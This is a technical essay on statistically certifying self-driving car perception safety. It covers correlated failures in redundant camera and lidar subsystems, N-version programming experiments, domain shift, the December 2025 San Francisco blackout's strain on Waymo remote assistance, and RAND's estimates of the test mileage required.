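Suppose that each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p. The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems miss the danger. There are three possible pairs, and each pair fails with probability at most cp², so the system misses the danger with probability at most 3cp². The same reasoning applies to false alarms, and adding the two gives

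P(miss or false alarm) ≤ 6cp²

If p is 1 in 100,000 and c is 1, this comes to 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a developer needs on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹, and can test each subsystem separately. The formula also allows for some dependence. If c were 100, p would have to be ten times smaller, so the test would need only about ten times as much data.

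Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a small c for physical reasons. Bad weather affects cameras, but radar works well in it. Irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but generally don't affect cameras. The researchers also expect cameras and lidar to make different mistakes in fog, heavy rain and snow, with cameras missing objects and lidar detecting false ones because particles in the air reflect its light. This is a good reason to count misses and false alarms separately. But fog can also stop a lidar's light from reaching a pedestrian, and then both sensors miss the same person. The paper gives no measured value of c for any pair of sensors.

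### From trillions of frames to millions

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much the product argument could save, and then tested its main assumption. They began with the number of labelled camera frames needed to show directly that a perception system is safer than human drivers. The table gives their calculation, which starts from the distance driven per traffic death in Germany in 2019.

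| Step | Frames, best case | Frames, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per death: 250 million km with a frame every 10 m, or 2.5 billion km with a frame every metre | 25 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Confidence of 95% (× 3) or 99.99% (× 9.2) | 75 billion | 23 trillion |
| 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers | 750 billion | 2,300 trillion |
| Perception may cause half or a tenth of the accepted deaths | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

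Several of these factors are ad hoc assumptions, as Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge, but even the best case is far from feasible. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling 1.5 trillion frames would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of the country's economic output in 2019. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100.

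In the best case, the perception system is allowed to cause one death per 5 billion kilometres. If it has two independent subsystems, each can fail once per 71,000 kilometres and the system will still meet that target, since 71,000 squared is about 5 billion. For 95% confidence in both results together, the developer has to test each subsystem at 97.5% confidence, which raises the required failure-free distance from 3 to about 3.7 times the target distance per failure. Each subsystem then needs about 261,000 failure-free kilometres. With a frame every ten metres and separate test data for each subsystem, that makes 52 million frames, about 28,700 times fewer than testing the whole system would require.

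A third independent subsystem would reduce the required test data even further. Gottschalk and colleagues give a reduction factor of about 975,000, but they seem to have left out the correction for confidence that they applied to two subsystems. With that correction, the factor is about 713,000, which leaves 2.1 million frames to label. A developer could afford to label the frames required under either factor.

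### The effect of a small correlation

The saving shrinks quickly if the subsystems tend to fail together. Let p be the failure probability of each subsystem and ρ the error correlation, which is the covariance of the two failure indicators divided by p(1 − p). The covariance is the probability that both fail minus p², so

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

When p is small, ρ is roughly the share of one subsystem's failures in which the other fails too. A correlation of 0.01 means that the radar and lidar subsystem misses about 1% of the pedestrians that the camera subsystem misses. If the subsystems were independent and each failed once per 71,000 kilometres, the second would fail in 0.0014% of the kilometres in which the first did. With ρ = 0.01, they fail together about once per 7 million kilometres, 700 times as often as the target allows.

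To meet the target at this correlation, each subsystem may fail only once per 50 million kilometres. Testing the subsystems separately then reduces the data required for a direct test by a factor of 100, or about 40 after correcting for confidence and the separate test data. The developer still needs 37 billion frames. A third subsystem with equally low correlations would raise the factor of 100 to about 1,000. Gottschalk and colleagues add that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature.

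The two papers reach opposite conclusions partly because they describe dependence differently. For small p, c is about 1 + ρ/p, so the 0.01 correlation in this example corresponds to a c of about 700. Assuming that c is at most 2 means assuming that ρ is no larger than p. The difference matters more as the subsystems improve, because halving p cuts joint failures to a quarter if c stays constant but only roughly halves them if ρ stays constant.

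Which of these happens depends on how engineers remove the failures. Suppose they fix half of each subsystem's failures. If they choose them independently for each subsystem, a quarter of the joint failures remain and c stays the same. If they fix the same situations in both subsystems, perhaps because both teams work from the same list of incidents, half of the joint failures remain and ρ stays the same. Neither paper offers evidence about which case is closer to real driving systems.

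### The data needed to prove independence

A developer could try to show by testing that the correlation is small enough. In the best case the true correlation is zero, and the estimate from N kilometres then has a standard error of about 1/√N. For independence to save as much as promised, ρ has to be no larger than p. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore require the margin of error, z/√N, to be at most p, where z is set by the confidence level. Since p² is the tolerated failure rate of the whole system,

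N ≈ z² / (tolerated failure rate)

This formula has the same form as the one for the direct test, with z² in place of 3. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and z² is 3.84, so with a target of one failure per 5 billion kilometres the developer needs about 19 billion kilometres, compared with 15 billion for the direct test.

Gottschalk and colleagues give z² as 2.706 at 95% confidence and 13.831 at 99.99%. These are the squares of the one-sided quantiles 1.645 and 3.719, although the paper's formula is for a two-sided interval, which requires 3.84 and 15.14. A one-sided test would be reasonable, since only positive correlation is dangerous, but it needs a different formula. The difference is at most 42% and doesn't affect the conclusion.

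Counting failures gives the same result. To show that the radar and lidar subsystem fails in no more than 1 in 71,000 of the kilometres in which the camera subsystem fails, the developer must observe about 212,000 camera failures without a joint failure. If the camera subsystem fails once per 71,000 kilometres, that takes 15 billion kilometres of driving. Both subsystems must run together over that distance, so testing their independence amounts to testing the combined system directly.

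NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) had made this objection thirty years earlier in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They considered a system with three versions of a program, each of which fails once in a million runs. The versions run once per second, with a vote after every run. If their failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If not, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about once in 100 hours. For the system to be extremely reliable, each pair of versions must fail together extremely rarely. Showing that by experiment takes as long as testing the whole system, so a claim of independence at such low rates has to rest on something other than test results.

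### Experiments with small networks

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between neural networks on simple image tasks. They trained pairs of networks on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and on CIFAR10, small colour photographs of animals and machines. They varied whether the networks in each pair shared the same training images, architecture and method of setting the initial weights.

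Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference, and the correlation on the letters stayed at 0.71. Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlation to about 0.58 on the letters and 0.65 on the photographs. Statistical tests rejected independence in every case. With separate images, each network misread about 10% of the letters. Two independent networks with that error rate would both misread about 1% of the letters, but with a correlation of 0.58, both misread about 6.5%.

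The correlation was lower on images where the networks were less certain. The researchers sorted the images into eight equal groups by the entropy of the two networks' outputs, a measure of uncertainty. In the most uncertain group, the correlation between networks that differed in all three respects fell to 0.27 on the letters and 0.23 on the photographs. In the most confident group it was close to 1, though this figure is presumably based on few errors. A handwritten letter that looks exactly like a different one would have this effect, since both networks would be confident and wrong. Such shared errors are particularly dangerous in driving, because neither subsystem's confidence score would give any warning.

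The researchers then trained two networks jointly and penalised each for repeating the other's mistakes. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation on the letters to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to roughly 72%. By the formula above, the two networks would both misread about 7% of the letters without the penalty and up to 14% with the strong one. Lowering the correlation therefore doesn't help if it is done by making the subsystems worse.

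With the moderate penalty, the correlation in the most uncertain group of letters fell to 0.07, though on the photographs it was still 0.21. The researchers considered even 0.07 too high to assume independence within that group. Another form of training produced negative correlations, but it improved the networks' combined results even less.

Giving the networks different views helped more than any of this. The researchers used 3D-MNIST, a dataset of three-dimensional handwritten digits, and showed each of five networks the same digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.25 without any special training. Each network alone was right for only 70% to 82% of the digits, but at least one of the five was right for 97%. Penalising shared mistakes did not improve this further.

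For two subsystems, a correlation of 0.25 reduces the test data needed by at most a factor of four. Based on the lowest correlations they observed, Gottschalk and colleagues expected a reduction of no more than a factor of ten, which would still require at least 150 billion frames.

We cannot infer from these experiments how strongly the failures of a camera and a lidar subsystem are correlated. The five views came from the same digital object, so none corresponds to a sensor that keeps working in the dark or measures distance directly. The networks also failed on 10% to 30% of the images, whereas the product argument requires subsystems that fail about once per 71,000 kilometres, and the correlation among such rare failures could be higher or lower. The researchers say that their results do not transfer directly to physically different sensors. The results do show that separate training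 data and separate designs are not enough to make errors independent, so a developer who relies on independence needs to give further reasons for it.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers tested the same assumption in the 1980s with programs written by people. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the computer takes the majority answer. Its advocates argued that each program could then be less reliable and that validation would cost less. The argument for redundant driving subsystems is similar.

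*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this assumption with 27 programs written separately by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

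The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet as many as eight programs failed on the same input. The published ranges allow failure rates of up to 1% for four of the other programs and 0.1% for the remaining seventeen. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, the chance of eight failing on the same input in a million tests would have been less than one in ten billion. Ganssle, who edits an engineering newsletter, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that their data reject the model of independence at the 99% confidence level.

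The likely explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a mathematical model of this effect. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on half of the hard inputs and no others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as often, even though neither influences the other.

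Knight and Leveson's experiment used students rather than professional safety engineers, and its single missile problem may be unusual. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out. Knight and Leveson accepted that two students could make the same mistake after using the same textbook, and versions from the same language model could well share its mistakes in the same way.

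### Sensors that fail for different reasons

The best reply to these experiments is that cameras and radar differ more than two students or two networks do. If darkness is hard only for the camera and metal clutter only for the radar, the two have trouble in different situations. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe an extension of the model of difficulty in which developers deliberately use different methods. Two subsystems can then fail together less often than independent ones would, because a situation that is hard for one tends to be easy for the other. They add that it is debatable whether developers can achieve this in practice, and that nobody is likely to be certain of it for a particular pair.

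This reply is plausible for failures that start in the sensor, but weaker for failures in the software that interprets the data. Suppose that neither subsystem's training data contain a person lying on the road. The camera may record a clear image and the lidar a clear shape, and both subsystems may still classify the person as debris. Both may also rely on the same map. Physical separation doesn't rule out a common cause either. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

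### Bounds that assume less than independence

The most cautious option is to assume nothing about how the subsystems' failures depend on each other. Two subsystems can't both fail more often than the more reliable one fails, so the smaller of the two failure rates is an upper bound for the system. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, use this reasoning for successive sensor readings by one car as it approaches an obstacle. In their example, the car meets less than one obstacle per 100 kilometres, and a single reading fails to trigger the brakes less than once in 1,000 cases. They conclude that the car collides less than once per 100,000 kilometres, without relying on another reading to detect the obstacle. For two subsystems, this bound is safe but saves no test data, because one of them has to meet the full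 target alone.

Littlewood and Povyakalo look for an approach in between. They start from a real protection system that was allowed to fail at most once per million demands. Engineers had estimated that one of its two channels would fail once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 100. They argued that these estimates could be multiplied because they were cautious enough to offset some dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that this uses caution about each channel to offset optimism about joint failures, without measuring either the caution or the optimism.

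Instead, they ask an assessor for one number: the probability d that the channels fail together more often than independent channels would. In the remaining cases, which they call "not worse than independence", the joint failure probability is at most the product. If the assessor's doubt is justified, they assume the worst, which is that the system fails as often as its better channel. With a as the failure probability of the better channel and b as that of the other, the average is at most

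ab(1 − d) + ad

If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor's doubt is 10%, the bound is about 1 in 10,000, far worse than the 1 in a million that independence would give. If the whole system then handles 2,000 demands without a failure, the bound improves to about 1 in 48,000, and the doubt falls below 4%. The assessor's belief and the joint test support each other, so the test can be shorter than one that treats the system as a black box.

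We can apply their formula to Weast's target of one failure per 10 million hours by treating each hour as a demand. Each of the two subsystems fails once per 10,000 hours. Without joint testing, the assessor's doubt would have to be below 0.09%. With a doubt of 10%, the system would need about 440,000 hours without a joint failure, or 13 million miles at 30 mph. That is much more than the 30,000 hours per subsystem in the product argument, but far less than the 30 million hours of a direct test. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the bound is an average over the assessor's beliefs rather than a limit at 95% confidence, and it assumes the subsystems' failure rates are known.

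Much also depends on the assessor's original opinion. If the error correlation were 0.01, these two subsystems would fail together about once per million hours, ten times the target rate. They would still have an almost two-in-three chance of completing the 440,000 hours without a joint failure.

Littlewood and Povyakalo consider finding a credible value for the doubt the hardest part of their method. The only figure they found comes from Knight and Leveson's programs. A statistical test did not reject "not worse than independence" for 139 of 162 pairs of these programs, which suggests a doubt of about 14%. But some of those pairs may have failed too rarely for the test to detect any dependence, and the programs were nothing like a real protection system.

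They would prefer records of how often the channels disagree in real systems, but knew of no such published data. A fleet with two full perception subsystems could collect it on every trip by recording each pedestrian that one subsystem detects and the other misses. Those records would leave out the most important cases, the pedestrians that both subsystems miss, so the developer would also have to check a sample of the trip recordings by hand.

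## How domain shift changes the correlation between subsystems

The measured rate at which a fleet's two perception subsystems fail together applies only to the mix of weather, light and traffic in which the fleet drove. In a different mix, the subsystems may fail together far more often, even if each subsystem's failure rate in every kind of situation stays the same.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) use two coins to illustrate how a shared condition can correlate outcomes that don't affect each other. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Before each toss, one of the two conditions is chosen for both coins, with equal probability. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. Instead, both land tails in 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5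 × 0.6², or 26%, of tosses. A tail on the first coin is evidence of the second condition, under which the other coin is also more likely to land tails.

### The covariance across conditions

The same calculation works for a camera subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem. Let pᵢ be the share of kilometres in condition i, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the probabilities per kilometre that the first and the second subsystem fail there. Their average failure rates are

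A = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₘaₘ

B = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … + pₘbₘ

Assume that the failures are independent within each condition. Both subsystems then fail in a kilometre of condition i with probability aᵢbᵢ, and the overall rate of joint failure is

J = p₁a₁b₁ + p₂a₂b₂ + … + pₘaₘbₘ

To compare J with the product AB, write each rate as the average plus a deviation from it, and multiply out:

aᵢbᵢ = AB + A(bᵢ − B) + B(aᵢ − A) + (aᵢ − A)(bᵢ − B)

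When we average this over all conditions, the second and third terms vanish, because deviations from an average cancel out. That leaves

J = AB + Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − A)(bᵢ − B)

The sum is the covariance of the two failure rates across conditions. It is positive if conditions that are bad for one subsystem tend to be bad for the other, and negative if they tend to be good for the other. It is zero if either subsystem fails equally often in every condition. Dividing the covariance by √(A(1 − A)B(1 − B)) gives the error correlation ρ.

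The correlation depends on the operational profile as well as the two subsystems, because the shares pᵢ enter both the covariance and the averages A and B. A developer therefore can't measure it in one city and treat it as a fixed property of the hardware and software. Failures that are uncorrelated in rain and uncorrelated on dry roads can still be correlated over a year that contains both.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

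Eckhardt and Lee developed this reasoning at NASA for programs that separate teams write to one specification. They define θ(x) as the proportion of all programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. They call it the intensity of coincident errors, and later authors call it the difficulty function. They also use a usage distribution, which gives the probability of each input in use, much as an operational profile does for driving conditions.

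Two programs picked at random both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², where θ(x) is the difficulty of x. Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Because the variance is never negative, the programs fail together on average at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low failure rate is not evidence of independence, because the variance can be large compared with the square of a small average.

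In one of their invented examples, no program fails on 98.98% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the others. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 4 inputs in 100 million, but in this example they both fail on about 6 in a million, roughly 150 times as many. A system that takes the majority answer of five programs would have a failure rate more than 100,000 times lower than that of a single program if failures were independent, but here the rate is only about 100 times lower. To bring the failure probability below one in a billion, five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but this system needs seventeen.

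In another example, Eckhardt and Lee made the hard inputs harder and more common. The average program then failed 11 times as often, and the number of programs needed for a failure probability below one in a billion rose from nine to twenty-one. By the same figures, two programs would fail together 21 times as often. They were studying difficulty rather than domain shift, but a fleet that moves to a city with harder traffic would face a similar change.

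Adding subsystems can even increase failures if the subsystems vote. When more than half of all programs get an input wrong, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Suppose a car follows the majority of three subsystems, each of which fails in 60% of whiteouts. If they fail independently within whiteouts, the majority is wrong in about 65% of whiteouts.

The argument doesn't require faulty software. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two identical pumps, either of which is sufficient. If each pump has a 10% chance of failing to start whatever the circumstances, both fail in 1% of emergencies. But if one emergency in ten is so severe that every pump of this type fails, and no pump fails in the rest, both fail in 10% of emergencies and the second pump is useless. Tests of single pumps would show a 10% failure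 rate in both cases. In Littlewood's model, which builds on earlier work by R. P. Hughes, the environment also includes maintenance. A robotaxi fleet's environment would thus include poor sensor cleaning at a depot, which could impair the cameras and the lidar together.

### When storms become more common

Suppose that each of a car's two subsystems fails once per 100,000 kilometres in clear weather and once per 100 kilometres in a storm, independently within each condition. In the test city, 1 kilometre in 100,000 is in a storm. The average failure rate of each subsystem is

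0.99999 × 1/100,000 + 0.00001 × 1/100 ≈ 1.01 per 100,000 kilometres

and the rate of joint failure is

0.99999 × (1/100,000)² + 0.00001 × (1/100)² ≈ 1.1 per billion kilometres.

The car then enters service in a city where 1 kilometre in 1,000 is driven in a storm. The failure rate of each subsystem only doubles, to 2.0 per 100,000 kilometres, but joint failures become 91 times as frequent, at 100 per billion kilometres. The table also covers cities with more storms. Its last column is the joint failure rate divided by the product of the two separate rates, so a value of 1 means that the subsystems fail together as often as they would if they were independent.

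| Kilometres in storms | Failures of each subsystem per 100,000 km | Joint failures per billion km | ρ | Joint rate ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 0.0001 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 0.005 | 250 |
| 3 in 100 | 31 | 3,000 | 0.009 | 31 |
| Half | 500 | 50,000 | 0.005 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 1 |

In the test city, storms cause only 1% of each subsystem's failures but about 91% of the joint failures. A developer who tests the subsystems separately would therefore have little reason to pay attention to storms. Each subsystem's overall failure rate would hardly change without them, and a test of a few hundred thousand kilometres would include only a few kilometres of storm.

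The developer would also see little cause for alarm in the new city. Multiplying the subsystems' new failure rates gives an estimate of one joint failure per 2.5 billion kilometres, about four times the rate predicted for the test city, but the true rate is one per 10 million kilometres.

Engineers who know that failures aren't independent often correct for this with a single number. One such number is the beta factor, which Littlewood describes as the probability that, when one channel of a redundant system fails, a common cause has also disabled the others. For hardware, he cites work that claims some data support values between 0.07 and 0.4. Suppose the developer had observed joint failures in the test city and found that the second subsystem fails in 0.011% of the kilometres in which the first does. Applying that percentage to the doubled failure rate in the new city gives about 2.2 joint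 failures per billion kilometres, but the true rate is 46 times as high. Measuring dependence is better than assuming independence, but the result is still an average over the test profile and can be wrong when the profile changes.

If the developer knows each subsystem's failure rate in each condition, it can recalculate the joint failure rate for the new city by changing the share of each condition, as with the failure rate of a single system. This works only if the subsystems fail independently within each condition and have the same failure rates in storms in both cities. The overall average doesn't provide the separate failure rates for storms that this calculation needs.

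### A lower correlation with more joint failures

In a place with permanent storms, the correlation in the example is zero. All the driving is in one condition, so a failure of one subsystem gives no further information about the conditions the other faces. But the two subsystems fail together once per 10,000 kilometres, more often than in any other row of the table. Two other places have the same correlation, 0.005, although one has storms in 1 kilometre out of 1,000 and the other in half of them. Joint failures are 500 times as frequent in the stormier place.

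The ratio in the last column is no better as a measure of danger. Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest it as a way to express dependence, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set the upper limit c for it. It rises from 11 to 250 and then falls to 1 as storms become permanent. Both measures compare joint failures with the subsystems' own failure rates, so they can fall simply because the subsystems fail more often separately.

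Darkness can have this effect because a camera needs outside light, while a lidar supplies its own. In the simulated tests by Sun and colleagues, night cut the detection score of a camera network by two thirds. Suppose that half of all driving in the city with 1 stormy kilometre in 1,000 now takes place on clear nights, when the camera subsystem fails once per 1,000 kilometres and the radar and lidar subsystem does as well as by day. The camera subsystem then fails about 26 times as often as before, but the other subsystem keeps working during nearly all of the additional failures. The correlation drops from 0.005 to 0.0009 and the ratio from 250 to 10, yet joint failures become slightly more frequent, rising from 100 to 105 per billion kilometres.

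A developer who watched only the correlation would wrongly think that the pair had become safer. The risk to passengers and pedestrians comes from joint failures, whose rate depends on the product aᵢbᵢ in each condition and on how common that condition is. A condition that is moderately bad for both subsystems may therefore add more joint failures than one that is very bad for one subsystem but in which the other still works well.

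### Subsystems with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all teams develop their programs by the same method, so the programs share one difficulty function. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and for two programs developed by different methods, the covariance between their difficulty functions replaces the variance in the original formula. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so the two programs could theoretically fail together less often than if they failed independently.

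Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the covariance was positive in the data from Knight and Leveson's 27 programs and negative in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. They describe the second case as rather contrived. Both calculations required many programs per method, which nobody has for a real product. They also saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system.

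Cameras and lidar are a more natural example than two ways of writing software. Suppose a camera subsystem fails once per 1,000 kilometres at night and once per 100,000 kilometres by day, while a lidar subsystem does the reverse, perhaps because bright sunlight interferes with it. If half of the driving is at night, each fails about once per 2,000 kilometres overall. Independent subsystems with these overall rates would fail together once per 3.9 million kilometres, but these two fail together only once per 100 million. The joint failure rate would stay the same if 90% of the driving were at night, because the product aᵢbᵢ is equally small by day and by night.

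Storms can cancel this advantage. If 1 kilometre in 1,000 is in a storm in which each subsystem fails once per 100 kilometres, joint failures become 11 times as frequent, though they are still rarer than independence would predict. With 3 stormy kilometres in 1,000, they are more frequent than independence would predict, so the covariance has changed from negative to positive. Joint failures nearly triple between the two cases, while the failure rate of each subsystem rises by less than 4%. Evidence from a dry city that the two subsystems compensate for each other therefore does not show that they do so in a slightly stormier one.

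Different weaknesses still help when the covariance is positive. If two subsystems fail independently within each condition, with probabilities a and b, they fail together with probability ab, which is at most (a² + b²)/2. A camera subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem will therefore fail together no more often than the average of two other designs, one with two camera subsystems and one with two radar and lidar subsystems. But the less reliable subsystem may fail so often that the mixed design is worse than two subsystems of the better type. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where pairing the best development method with a very different but much poorer one may produce a less reliable system than using the best method twice.

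They also caution that using different physical principles may help less than expected, because the developers of both subsystems' software may have found the same situations difficult. In terms of the formula, darkness may affect the two subsystems differently, while an unfamiliar vehicle on the same road is bad for both. A developer should therefore define conditions by what is on the road as well as by weather and light.

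### Dependence within a condition

All these calculations assume that failures are independent within each condition. Littlewood and colleagues consider this unlikely for most pairs of programs, because inputs of one class tend to pose similar problems to both teams. When it is false, the formula for joint failure has a third term, the average covariance within the conditions:

J = AB + covariance across conditions + average covariance within conditions

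How we divide driving into conditions determines how much of the dependence falls in each term. Suppose that each subsystem fails once per 10 kilometres in the heaviest tenth of a storm and never in the rest, so that it fails once per 100 kilometres of storm on average. If we treat all storms as one condition and assume independence, we would calculate that both fail together once per 10,000 kilometres of storm. The true figure is once per 1,000, since both fail in one hundredth of the heaviest tenth. Splitting storms into heavy and light would give the right answer, but the developer would then need failure rates for heavy storms, where there are even fewer test kilometres.

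Littlewood and colleagues derive a rule for regulators from this problem. If failures within each condition are independent or positively correlated, the true joint failure rate can't be lower than the sum of pᵢaᵢbᵢ over all conditions, so a regulator can reject any claim of a lower rate. In the city with 1 stormy kilometre in 1,000, a developer could claim at best one joint failure per 10 million kilometres, even though the product of the average rates is one per 2.5 billion. The true rate could still be higher than the developer claims, because the sum is only a lower bound.

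The correlation between subsystems can also differ between groups of inputs. In the experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, the correlation between two networks was much lower on letters they classified with low confidence than on those they classified with high confidence. A different mix of clear and ambiguous letters would therefore probably change the overall correlation. This result may not carry over to driving, because the experiments used letters rather than road scenes and both networks processed the same kind of image.

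The order in which conditions occur can matter too. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two programs can fail independently at every step within each operating condition without failing independently over a whole mission. Suppose a sensor that fails stays out of action until the end of a 100-kilometre trip, so the car is unprotected if both subsystems fail at any time during the trip. Suppose also that two cities each have 1% of their kilometres in storms, with the same failure rates as before. In the first city, every trip includes exactly 1 kilometre of storm, and both subsystems fail on about 1 trip in 8,000. In the second, one trip in a hundred takes place entirely in a storm and the rest are clear, and both subsystems fail on about 1 trip in 250. The rate per trip is about 33 times as high in the second city, although both cities have the same operational profile per kilometre.

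Past correlations say nothing about a condition that the tests lacked altogether, so the developer can't calculate its contribution to joint failure.

### The San Francisco blackout

A backup can also fail because many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The blackout caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

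The remote staff are a fallback rather than a strictly redundant subsystem, since a car consults them only when it is unsure, but the same covariance applies. On an ordinary day, few cars need help and the staff can answer quickly. In the blackout, the condition that made the cars unsure also slowed the staff's responses.

Remote assistance can become overloaded abruptly when many cars need help at once. Suppose 50 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 100 requests a minute. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 asks for help once every 100 minutes, the fleet sends 10 requests a minute. If dark traffic signals make each car ask every five minutes, the fleet sends 200 a minute and the backlog grows by 100 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has 1,000 others ahead of it and must wait another ten minutes. The real numbers are unknown. Waymo declined to disclose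 its ratio of remote operators to cars at a hearing in March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

The timing of the problems fits this explanation. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the cars coped early in the blackout by treating dark junctions as four-way stops, and that remote checks built up towards evening as the cars encountered more of these junctions. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once. The hotline was the city's second fallback for clearing a stalled car, and it failed in the same conditions as the remote checks.

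In its account of the hearing, SFCTA reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, citing city officials who used Waymo's data. One car can stop several times, so the number of cars may have been lower. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

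Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the shortage of remote help, although the software's caution created the demand for it. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they worked during smaller outages. But those outages tested how a car handles a dark signal when help is available, so they were poor evidence about a blackout across much of the city, when remote help was short, even if each dark junction looked the same to the car.

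When a fleet shares remote staff, the conditions each car faces include how many other cars need help at the same time. A car tested alone could cross thousands of intersections with dark traffic signals without ever waiting behind another car's request. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. He thought this would be difficult under an approach that treats each vehicle and its remote help as independent of the rest.

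After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing, the company's director of product management said that cars with this information don't need to contact remote staff. This should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but it also removes a human check from every crossing, so a mistake in how the software handles dark signals would affect the whole fleet at once. Until Waymo learns of an outage, the cars may also still send their requests to the same staff.

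## What a finite number of test kilometres can certify

A developer that can't show that its subsystems fail independently has to test the car as a whole. In their RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) examined whether test driving alone can show that automated cars are safe. Later work on this question usually starts from their figures.

### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock took US traffic as the human benchmark. In 2013 it caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. They used a rate of 190 reported crashes over the same distance. Adding estimates of unreported cases raises the injury rate to 103 and the crash rate to 382.

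By the zero-failure bound, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The same test for injuries requires about 4 million miles without an injury. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

A fleet that has had deaths needs far more driving. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer has to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet whose true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers must drive about 5 billion miles to show that it is safer. About 43 people would die during that driving. By the formula behind this figure, the fleet would still have only about an even chance of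 a statistically significant result.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Miles | 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| Show that a fleet with a 20% lower death rate is safer | 5 billion | 230 years | 24 years |
| Estimate a human-like death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |

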